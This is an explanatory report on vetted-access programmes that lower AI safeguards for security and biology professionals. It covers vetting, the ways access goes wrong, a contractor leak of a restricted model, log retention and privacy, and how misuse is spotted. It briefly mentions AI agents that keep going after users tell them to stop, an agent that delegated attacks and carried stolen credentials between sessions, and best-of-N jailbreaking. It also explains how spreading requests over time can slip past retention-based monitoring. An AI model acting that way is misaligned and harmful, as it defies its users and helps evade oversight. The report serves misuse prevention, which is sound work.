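# Detecting and handling misuse by users already approved for high-risk AI capabilities

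## Who the approved users are and how their access goes wrong

Trusted access programmes give vetted professionals, mostly in computer security and biology, a version of an AI company's models with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run them. Applicants prove who they are, describe their work and accept conditions. If the company agrees, it grants an access tier, which is a level of access with some of the model's safeguards lowered. An approved user is a person or organisation that has passed the checks, and the approved scope is the work, systems and people that the approval covers.

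Approving a customer doesn't rule out misuse. People lie on forms, and after a company has checked them they may change jobs, lose passwords or lend out their accounts. The company therefore needs to plan what records to keep, how to spot misuse, when to check people again, and when to take access away. Security specialists use the word "insider" for someone who abuses access that an organisation gave them. Here, the insiders are customers whom the AI company has admitted to a tier, not its own employees.

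### Why companies lower safeguards for some people

A model's ordinary defences rely on the text of a conversation. The model may refuse a request, or a safety classifier (an automated system that judges whether a request, an answer or a run of activity looks harmful) may block it. In computer security, the text often doesn't show whether the user means harm. For example, a penetration tester, hired by a mail server's owner to break in and report the weak points, needs working code that exploits a known flaw in the server to show that the flaw is real. A criminal needs the same code and might ask for it in the same words. Refusing both users deprives the tester of a good tool, while helping both gives the criminal an exploit.

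A defender's request and an attacker's differ in who is asking and whether the server's owner gave permission, and neither fact is in the conversation. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its security programme, calls these capabilities force multipliers for defenders and acknowledges that attackers may want the same tools. OpenAI gives this as its reason for requiring identification and a professional use case. It also tells applicants that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

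Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Customers can also benefit from the stronger model without interacting with it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm. A user who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less room to do that. By this reasoning, approved users with direct access are the customers who most need watching.

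There are also many more approved users than before. Anthropic began in April 2026 with roughly 50 organisations. By June it had about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and the new ones came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications. In October Anthropic opened a tiered programme that individual researchers can also join.

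### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms of that programme. As of December 2026, the programme has three tiers and covers Claude Mythos 5.2 and 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, offensive tools, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques |
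| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor sign-in, keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, keys replaced every seven days, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team conditions, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
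| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The programme loosens only the cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers still block some permitted work by mistake and says it is trying to reduce these errors.

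The keys in the table are API keys, strings of characters that a customer's software presents instead of a password. Anyone who copies one can use it, so Anthropic wants them to expire quickly. The page is inconsistent about keys for the upper two tiers. Its application checklist specifies keys that customers replace every seven days, but its set-up steps require customers to turn API keys off altogether. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant sign-in, which a fake login page cannot capture, and no longer allows long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends that customers move to Workload Identity Federation, under which a program proves its identity each time and receives a credential that soon expires.

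Customers attest to these controls, and Anthropic can check some better than others. Its console keeps a workspace inactive until settings such as key expiry meet the tier's requirements, but employers both run and vouch for the background checks on their employees.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to test them) gives its name, lead and approximate headcount, proves that the organisation has a security programme, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An established testing firm needs just one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government together review every application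 for Specialized Access in depth. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

A two-day review can establish that a person exists and works in security, but not much about what they intend now or will intend next year. Anthropic does try to anticipate some future risks. An earlier October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons an organisation might not be approved. They included the risk of diversion, meaning that access or its products pass to someone or some purpose that Anthropic never approved, and the risk that somebody could compel the customer to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

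By default, an approval covers only security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm needs a further approval for each service it offers clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model, and the client sees only deliverables that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers prompt the model themselves.

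### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI calls its equivalent Daybreak Trusted Access and divides it into Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work: sorting vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches hold. Businesses, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply. Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. OpenAI no longer takes individual applications for Red, though a few people may hold it as an exception.

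Anthropic's tiers differ mainly in the work they permit, while OpenAI's also differ in which models have reduced safeguards. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards until the customer has Red. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models only inside a workspace that also has Red approval. Every Red organisation is also eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. A second, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and a verified security set-up, and API customers must call it from an internet address agreed beforehand.

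After OpenAI approves access to Daybreak, an administrator must still enable it for particular people or projects, and someone must then switch it on for the request. OpenAI confines Daybreak to the organisation, workspace and project named in the approval, and forbids customers to resell it, pass requests through it for others or embed it in a product. OpenAI's abuse policy covers attacks on information systems and dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission or "in excess of granted authorization".

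Approval for cyber work does not cover biology. A penetration tester in one of Anthropic's cyber tiers is still subject to its biology safeguards, and the company has a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside the cyber one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the model's abilities in both fields as the reason for limiting it to vetted organisations.

### What the conditions make visible later

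These conditions matter to the company at least as much after approval as during the application, because most of them leave a trace that an investigator can use.

In Anthropic's console, an administrator adds each person to the workspace that carries the tier, so Anthropic can tell which account sent a request as well as which customer pays the bill. For the two upper tiers, the console also counts seats, and a customer that exceeds its limit loses the tier in all its workspaces until the number comes down. But Anthropic learns who holds a seat largely from the customer. An in-house red team gives Anthropic a headcount, not a roster, and its administrator can later add colleagues from the same team without a new application. On a Team plan (a subscription for small groups), Defense Access switches on for every user in the organisation, including those who aren't security specialists. If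 three colleagues share one login, their requests are all recorded under one person's name.

A separate workspace keeps sensitive traffic apart from other traffic. Anthropic's console won't attach a tier to a customer's default workspace, and OpenAI likewise asks for a non-default project. Exploit code is unremarkable in a workspace where a red team writes exploits, but it is a reason to look closer in one that runs a shop's customer service. OpenAI's switch for individual requests should help further, because it separates requests where a user asked for lowered safeguards from the same user's routine work.

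The stated scope gives the company a baseline. If a hospital group applied to analyse malware and six months later is using its account to work on the control systems of a dam, the company can ask why. But the applicant wrote the description, usually in general terms, and whether a test is legal often depends on a contract between the customer and a third party that the AI company hasn't seen. Anthropic's requirement that each test be authorised in advance is therefore more valuable than it looks, because there should be a document that an investigator can ask to see.

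Expiring keys and address lists serve the narrower purpose of limiting the use of stolen keys. A thief who steals a seven-day key loses access within a week unless they can steal the next one. A request to GPT-6 Cyber from an unlisted address fails, and repeated failures would justify a phone call to the customer.

### Five ways in which access goes wrong

Some applicants lie, most crudely by inventing a security firm. Anthropic guards against this by preferring evidence it can check itself, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and it usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. A real professional with a hidden purpose is much harder to catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), an account of operations the company had disrupted, describes an attacker with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and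 extorting the owners. The attacker claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had also infiltrated and extorted. An independent researcher might well show a bug-bounty profile to prove good faith.

A user whose application was entirely truthful can later start to misuse their access because of debts, a grievance, a new employer or pressure from a government. Nothing in their file changes when this happens, so the company can notice only if the user's activity changes or if it checks again.

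The strongest evidence is for stolen credentials. In the same September account, Anthropic describes how ShinyHunters affiliates stole their targets' AI API keys from the targets' software vendors. An attacker then used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit. Anthropic does not say that the key's owner belonged to an access tier, but the same method would work against an owner who did. Seven-day keys would have cut the three weeks to one, assuming the thief could no longer steal replacements. Theft also makes attribution unreliable, because the activity is logged under the victim's name. Worse, a thief who uses the model to attack the victim's own network may stay within the approved scope, because the approval covers those systems.

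Another problem is sharing and resale, where an approved user knowingly gives someone else access. Cases range from an analyst lending a login to a colleague in a hurry, to a start-up quietly building its product on access approved for internal use, to a market in accounts. All of these are diversion, and both companies prohibit them. Anthropic treats serving customers without explicit approval as grounds for removal from the programme. The company lowered its safeguards only because it knew who was making the requests, and after sharing or resale it no longer does. Some of the people who do this will think of it as a licensing matter.

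Approved users also drift beyond the scope of their approved work without meaning any harm. A tester might follow a connection from the client's network into a supplier's. A team approved for its own systems might help a subsidiary that has a separate Claude organisation, though Anthropic's approvals don't carry over from one organisation to another. This is probably the most common of the five failures, and it may be the hardest to judge from outside, because it looks like the same person doing the same job.

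Real cases will mix these failures. An employee who sells a key, for example, has turned and is also reselling. The company still needs to know which failure it is facing, because it should help a customer whose key was stolen but remove one who lied. Stricter vetting before approval mainly catches applicants who lie. It may screen out a few people who would have turned later, but it does very little about theft, sharing or drift, which can all happen to a customer the company was right to approve.

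### The Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports 12 named launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations.

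Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had reached the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who feared reprisal, and the group supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story ran.

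Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments, and that it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or touched its core systems.

The latest account comes from Anthropic's second Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, published in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed in it that a small number of contract workers at its data-labeling vendors had obtained an API key through a security flaw and run models their assignments did not cover. This access was possible for several weeks, including about two in which Mythos Preview was exposed without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed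 the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights (the files that make up the model itself) or reached customer data.

The Next Web does not link this incident to the one Bloomberg uncovered, but they are very likely the same. Both involve a vendor's staff and Mythos Preview in April, and Bloomberg's story on 21 April came exactly two weeks after the launch on 7 April. However, Bloomberg's sources described one contractor and a circle of forum friends, while Anthropic describes several contractors and, in this summary at least, no outsiders.

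If they are the same, the failure was mainly one of sharing, because the contractor had a legitimate reason to be in the vendor's environment and people with no such reason ended up using the model. It also involved some drift, since according to Anthropic the contractors themselves went beyond their assigned work. It would count as theft from an unwitting user only if the contractor's part was much smaller than Bloomberg's reporting suggests. The Next Web described the contractor as facilitating the access, at least to some extent.

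These people got in through Anthropic's supply chain and were not customers approved for a tier, so the case provides little evidence about whether the vetting of Glasswing partners worked. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. His point about numbers is fair, because if 200 organisations each filled the 25 seats of the top tier, 5,000 people would have the most permissive access that Anthropic sells. But the actual leak started with a contractor, who isn't included in his count of people at partner companies.

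Outsiders used Anthropic's most restricted model regularly for about two weeks, and the company learned of it from a tip, which is the detail most relevant to approved users. It then needed an hour and a half to respond. On the same contractor platforms, a setting meant for internal use had also switched off both the biology classifiers and the logging that would have sent suspicious traffic to a reviewer, from May 2025 to April 2026. It is not clear from the published accounts whether that is why nobody at Anthropic noticed the intruders.

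### Whether any company has confirmed misuse by an approved user

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have published a confirmed case of a customer misusing an access tier for which the company had directly approved them. The evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic and supports only a tentative conclusion.

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only reported case involving Fable or Mythos models was one of illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Every other case involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Some of the accounts behind those cases could have belonged to approved users, because Anthropic's cyber programme was lowering safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for approved customers during those months. Anthropic also presents its cases as the most notable and novel it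 found, not as a full count.

The contractor platforms are a far larger case. Roughly 50,000 people used them while the biology classifiers were off, producing about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, and Anthropic admits that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of weapons-builder it worries about. After the gap was discovered, The Next Web reports, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every human message for harmful biology. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could serve either good or harmful purposes.

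This is mildly reassuring about the base rate, the share of people with access who are misusing it. But the search covered only biology, most of the conversations were short, and the result depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Paid contractors who rate a model's answers also differ from security professionals who applied for access to exploit-writing capabilities, and nobody has published a base rate for the security professionals. Anthropic began offering Mythos-class models through the tiered programme only in October 2026, so an offender willing to wait before misusing them has had about two months to act.

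## Keeping records while protecting honest users' privacy

A company can investigate an approved user only with records it has already kept, so it must decide in advance what to store, where, for how long, and who may read it. Account records cover who signed in, when, from which address and with which tier switched on. They are easy to keep because they take little space and reveal little about the customer's business. Prompts and answers are much harder to handle because they are often the only evidence of what the user was trying to do, but in a security firm's account they may also contain a client's secrets, working exploits and unpatched flaws.

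### Why checking one request at a time misses misuse

A company can run a safety classifier on each request as it arrives and then delete the text. This is enough when a single request is plainly harmful, but it misses misuse that shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking, espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that the model will answer one of them, and a system that discards each attempt can't count them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds attackers who coordinate across accounts, and AI agents that carry on after the user has told them to stop.

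One operation in Anthropic's September misuse report targeted roughly 50 organisations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anyone checking a single session would have seen only part of the operation.

The problem is worse with approved users, because red teams routinely request working exploits. So the company has to rely much more on how requests relate to each other.

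In a hypothetical case, a tester at an approved security firm makes five requests over three weeks, in separate sessions and some of them through a colleague's account.

- On day 1, the tester asks which remote-access products regional hospitals tend to use.
- On day 6, they ask how an old flaw in one of those products works.
- On day 11, they want help confirming the flaw on a test machine.
- On day 17, they ask for a script that picks out the files containing personal records from a large collection.
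- On day 21, they ask for a firm but polite letter requesting payment within 72 hours.

Any one of these requests could be ordinary work, even the letter, if a client is late paying an invoice, but together they look like preparation for extorting a hospital. If the company keeps text for 30 days, it still has all five requests on day 21, and an automated system can link them. There may be an innocent explanation, but the company now has a reason to investigate.

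Now suppose the tester spreads the work over 45 days. On day 45 the company has only the text from days 16 to 45. The question about hospitals has been deleted, and the remaining text looks more like a normal job. Continuous monitoring helps, because on day 30 the system could still read everything since day 1, and a flag then would let the company preserve the material. A late tip from outside is less useful, because by day 60 only the text from the last third of the campaign is left, and by day 75 there is none.

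Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time", which could be longer or shorter than 30 days. A company could get some of the benefit of a longer window by deleting the text after 30 days and keeping classifier results and account records for longer. A short note that a user asked about hospital systems on day 1 would help an investigator on day 45. The note would also be a record of a named person's work, so it needs a deletion date too.

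### Thirty-day retention with logged human review

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Covered Models for 30 days. These are models whose abilities it considers risky enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Automated systems scan the stored text, and Anthropic then deletes it unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. By default, Anthropic holds both the data and the encryption keys, but eligible organisations can manage their own keys.

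By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A flag can allow controlled access to the text, but only for a small set of approved reviewers. The system logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers can't alter or suppress the log. Eligible customers can also get an audit log of access to their data.

These are good controls, but a log can only deter reviewers from reading something they shouldn't and help catch them afterward, and only if somebody checks it. The customer has the strongest motive to check, so I would make the customer's copy standard for every access tier, not optional.

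The controls also have to be switched on, and on Anthropic's contractor platforms the logging that feeds reviewers wasn't.

OpenAI's default is similar. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Outside contractors can read some of this material, but according to OpenAI's list of sub-processors (other firms that handle customer data on its behalf), a review contractor receives content only after it is flagged and keeps samples only during the review.

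Customers can also use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's cloud service. For the Fable models, AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and does any human review itself, and that Anthropic doesn't receive the text. If an AI company used this arrangement for an access tier, it would have to tell the cloud provider's reviewers what the customer is approved to do, because otherwise they could not tell an authorised test from an attack.

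For most OpenAI models, by contrast, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes keeping only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. This better protects honest users' privacy, but it would not help catch the invented tester if none of the five requests was flagged on arrival, because AWS would have no records to link.

### Plain zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the AI company doesn't keep the customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Classifiers still check each request during processing. Anthropic keeps the classifier results even under ZDR, and it makes exceptions to ZDR to meet legal duties and combat misuse. OpenAI still collects account and usage data that contains no customer content.

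When a classifier flags a request, the company may therefore know that an account sent something resembling malware at a certain time, but it can't read the request. Only the customer can, if it kept its own logs. This can hurt honest users too, because the text that would clear them may no longer exist.

Providers also keep some data under ZDR. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, and caches some data for up to 24 hours when customers use structured outputs. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and its staff review them. US law requires OpenAI to report such material.

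### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's attempt to monitor activity over time without holding the text. The customer keeps its prompts and answers in storage it controls, such as its own Amazon or Google cloud account, where it sets the access rules and can encrypt the data with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says these systems search for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials.

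When the system finds a worrying pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the alert from storage or feed it into the software the team already uses to track security alerts. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring. According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

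This moves work to the customer along with the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has people for that, but a five-person testing firm may not, and an independent researcher would be reviewing their own alerts. Red teams could also get a lot of alerts, since developing offensive tools is their job.

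Customers can choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately, so an auditor who knows only that a customer "uses EFS" can't tell which protections are in place. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer could delete everything after five days, the system could not link the invented tester's requests. A company using this design for an access tier should set a minimum retention period and check that the customer keeps to it.

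### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also lets automated systems examine related requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. In the version compatible with ZDR, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. The main difference from EFS is that after a flag, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and can share the relevant text if it wants to appeal.

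OpenAI therefore doesn't depend on the customer to report a problem, which matters most when the person reviewing the alert is the suspect. But the label "cyber, high severity" is weak evidence for cutting off a penetration tester, whose legitimate work might produce the same label.

OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for a particular customer who would otherwise have it, after notifying that customer in writing.

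Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. In its August preview, OpenAI promised customer-controlled keys for content stored on its own infrastructure. Its developer documentation says only that the logs are encrypted, and refers readers to an appendix of its technical white paper. The documentation adds that, for one interface, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. That sample could easily leave out some of the five requests in the example.

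Safety Retention goes further by letting OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag as a potential violation and letting its staff read it. OpenAI can impose it when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Retention of all other content stays the same. This seems a sensible way to match the intrusion to the level of suspicion, but it can't recover text that OpenAI never kept, and the advance notice gives a guilty customer time to change its behaviour.

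| Design | Who holds the text | Who holds the keys | What the AI company sees after a flag | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or eligible customers | The flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Plain ZDR | Nobody at the AI company | Not applicable | A classifier result without the text | The customer, if it kept logs |
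| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer, if it opts in | No conversation text; the customer reports back | The customer's security team |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer | Category and severity | The customer investigates; OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Private Retention | OpenAI | The customer, according to the August preview | Category and severity | Automated systems, with a legal exception |
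| Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI | The flagged content | OpenAI reviewers |

Under both newer designs, customers have to trust that the automated monitor does only what the company says. Encrypting stored text doesn't remove the need for that trust, because software has to decrypt the text to analyse it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses two technologies that could help. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a machine that the machine's operator can't normally inspect, and remote attestation gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which software is running there. Tetali argues that such tools give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

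### How the rules changed between June and December 2026

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule on 9 June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* applied the rule on every platform, including to customers who previously had zero data retention (ZDR).

The change caused particular trouble on Bedrock, where AWS had always kept customers' text from the companies that made the models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers now had to let AWS send prompts and answers to Anthropic, with possible human review. AWS released the setting with the models, without warning security teams. It also recorded changes to the setting in a different event stream from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a customer's existing alarms could miss an employee turning it on. Three days later Anthropic asked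 AWS to withdraw both models, citing a US export control directive, but accounts that had already opted in kept the sharing setting.

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's logging requirement. Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready, later extending the offer to Fable 5.2. By November AWS had also stopped offering to share content with model providers, and kept the old setting only for compatibility.

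CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Anthropic's temporary exemption covers only eligible customers' use of the Fable models in their internal business applications. Mythos is still subject to the 30-day retention minimum.

EFS entered public beta on 23 November and is not generally available as of early December. Support for Microsoft Foundry, another cloud service, is still to come. AWS says the temporary ZDR arrangement on Bedrock will end on 31 December, after which it will keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. Customers who need their own storage have only a few weeks to move, unless AWS extends the date.

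### The customers' case against retention

Many customers have no right to share the information in their prompts. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality, and sharing privileged material with another company may weaken its claim to keep that material out of court. Banks must follow rules about who may see the non-public information they hold. In the United States, a health provider needs a contract called a business associate agreement before another company can handle its patients' records. When Fable 5 launched, Bedrock customers who had such an agreement with AWS didn't know whether they needed another with Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI now describe arrangements for some health customers, so this obstacle is smaller than it was in June.

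Security professionals also object that stored logs could be stolen. A month of a red team's prompts may describe how to break into a client, with working code, before the client has fixed anything. An AI company that stores such logs for hundreds of approved organisations becomes a very attractive target. Even a thirty-day retention period, which is short for an investigator, gives a thief plenty of time to steal a working exploit and use it.

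Governments can also demand the data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, asked whether Anthropic could resist pressure from the US defence department to hand over customers' data. InfoQ reports that he was also concerned about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American providers control, even when it is stored abroad. One German practitioner called the June rule a deal breaker. The logs become more sensitive when the approval process also collects identity documents and employers' names, because together these records show who was working on which flaw.

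Customers who can't accept these data retention terms may use a weaker model, or run a downloadable one on their own machines, where no AI company can monitor its use. Retention can therefore drive away careful customers and reduce the company's oversight of their work.

### The companies' case for retention

The companies' best argument for keeping records is that some serious misuse can't be recognised without them. For example, if someone steals a customer's credentials, a change from the customer's normal behaviour may be the only sign of the theft, so monitoring also protects honest customers.

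Conversation history also helps to clear honest users. Anthropic says human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and dismissing false positives. If a tester asks for something alarming on Thursday, the contract and network details they supplied on Monday may explain it. Without Monday's text, the company has to either ignore the alert or restrict someone who did nothing wrong.

AI companies can also keep records for safety without using them for training, a use some customers fear. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in. But these policies don't protect stored records from theft or court orders.

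The availability of EFS and Private Safety Processing weakens the case for letting an AI company hold readable logs on general customers. The case is stronger for approved users, because monitoring has to make up for some of the blocking the company has relaxed.

### Zero retention inside an access tier

Anthropic's cyber programme requires data retention, but customers with an exemption may use it under zero data retention (ZDR). The policy for Covered Models limits the problem by keeping Mythos under the 30-day rule. However, the programme also lowers safeguards on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are not Covered Models, so an exempt red team could presumably write exploits with Opus 5.5 while Anthropic kept none of the text.

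Ordinary ZDR customers still face the full set of real-time safeguards, but an exempt approved user would have weaker blocking and no stored history, the worst combination for detecting misuse. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw its ZDR arrangement for Fable in response to misuse, but as with any such arrangement, it has to learn of the misuse first.

A better rule would require monitoring across requests wherever a company lowers safeguards. Large organisations with separate security teams could keep the text themselves under EFS or a similar design, with a fixed minimum retention period and an alert to the AI company when a serious flag appears. Individuals and very small firms can't provide an independent reviewer, so ordinary retention with tightly controlled human review suits them better. This gives small customers less privacy, so the company should offer them the same access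 logs and encryption options it offers banks.

### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't ban a 30-day log, but it does apply to these logs because an access tier links requests to identifiable professionals. Even a prompt containing only code can be personal data about the person who typed it. CX Today reports that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, but this overstates the law, which protects information about people, not trade secrets as such.

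The company needs a legal basis for the monitoring. Consent is usually a weak basis at work, because an employee who needs the tool can't easily refuse. The company would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, and would then have to show that the monitoring is necessary and that users' rights don't outweigh that interest. Less intrusive alternatives weaken that case, so a company that offers EFS or Private Safety Processing to some customers may find it harder to justify staff access to other customers' logs. Its best justification would be a reason specific to those customers' access tier, such as the lack of an independent reviewer on the customer's side.

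Users must also know what the AI company records and why, how long it keeps the records and who may receive them. The company often has no direct contact with a customer's employees, so the contract should specify who tells them. Such systematic monitoring will often require a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures that reduce them. The customer carries most of these duties if the AI company handles data only on the customer's instructions, but the AI company probably carries many of them itself if it decides to monitor people for its own safety purposes.

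Moving the logs to the customer protects its secrets from the AI company, but employees still have a privacy problem because their employer gets a detailed record of what they asked. Under the GDPR, an employer that collects logs to detect misuse can't freely reuse them to rate people's performance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect a worker whose employer had monitored his messages, partly because they had not properly examined whether the employer had notified him beforehand or could have used less intrusive means. In Germany, an employer that has a works council must give it a say before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

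If a Bedrock customer lets AWS spread requests across regions, AWS stores the retained text in the region that processed each request, which could make it harder to keep a promise to store data in one place. OpenAI's regional storage doesn't cover account details, usage data or other metadata.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Losing a tool that an independent tester needs to earn a living might count as such an effect. A company that receives only a category and a severity score should therefore have a person consider the user's explanation before it makes a lasting decision. It should also give the user a safe way to share the few prompts that would support that explanation.

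## Spotting misuse in approved users' activity

When a company reviews its records of approved users' activity, checking whether the activity fits the approved scope is more useful than looking for content that seems harmful. Looking for such content is a reasonable way to start with ordinary customers, but an approved red team produces it routinely because the company gave the team access for that purpose.

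### Why harmful-looking content is weak evidence

Evidence against a user is only useful if users who misuse their access are more likely to produce it than honest users. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the user is guilty divided by the chance of seeing it if they are innocent.

A classifier for exploit code might flag 90% of people who are preparing an attack and 0.1% of honest ordinary customers. An attacker is then 900 times as likely to be flagged as an honest customer, so a flag on an ordinary customer is strong evidence of an attack. In an approved red team, the same classifier might flag 85% of the honest members in a month, because their job is to write exploits. An attacker on that team is only about 1.06 times as likely to be flagged as an honest member, so a flag is almost no evidence of an attack.

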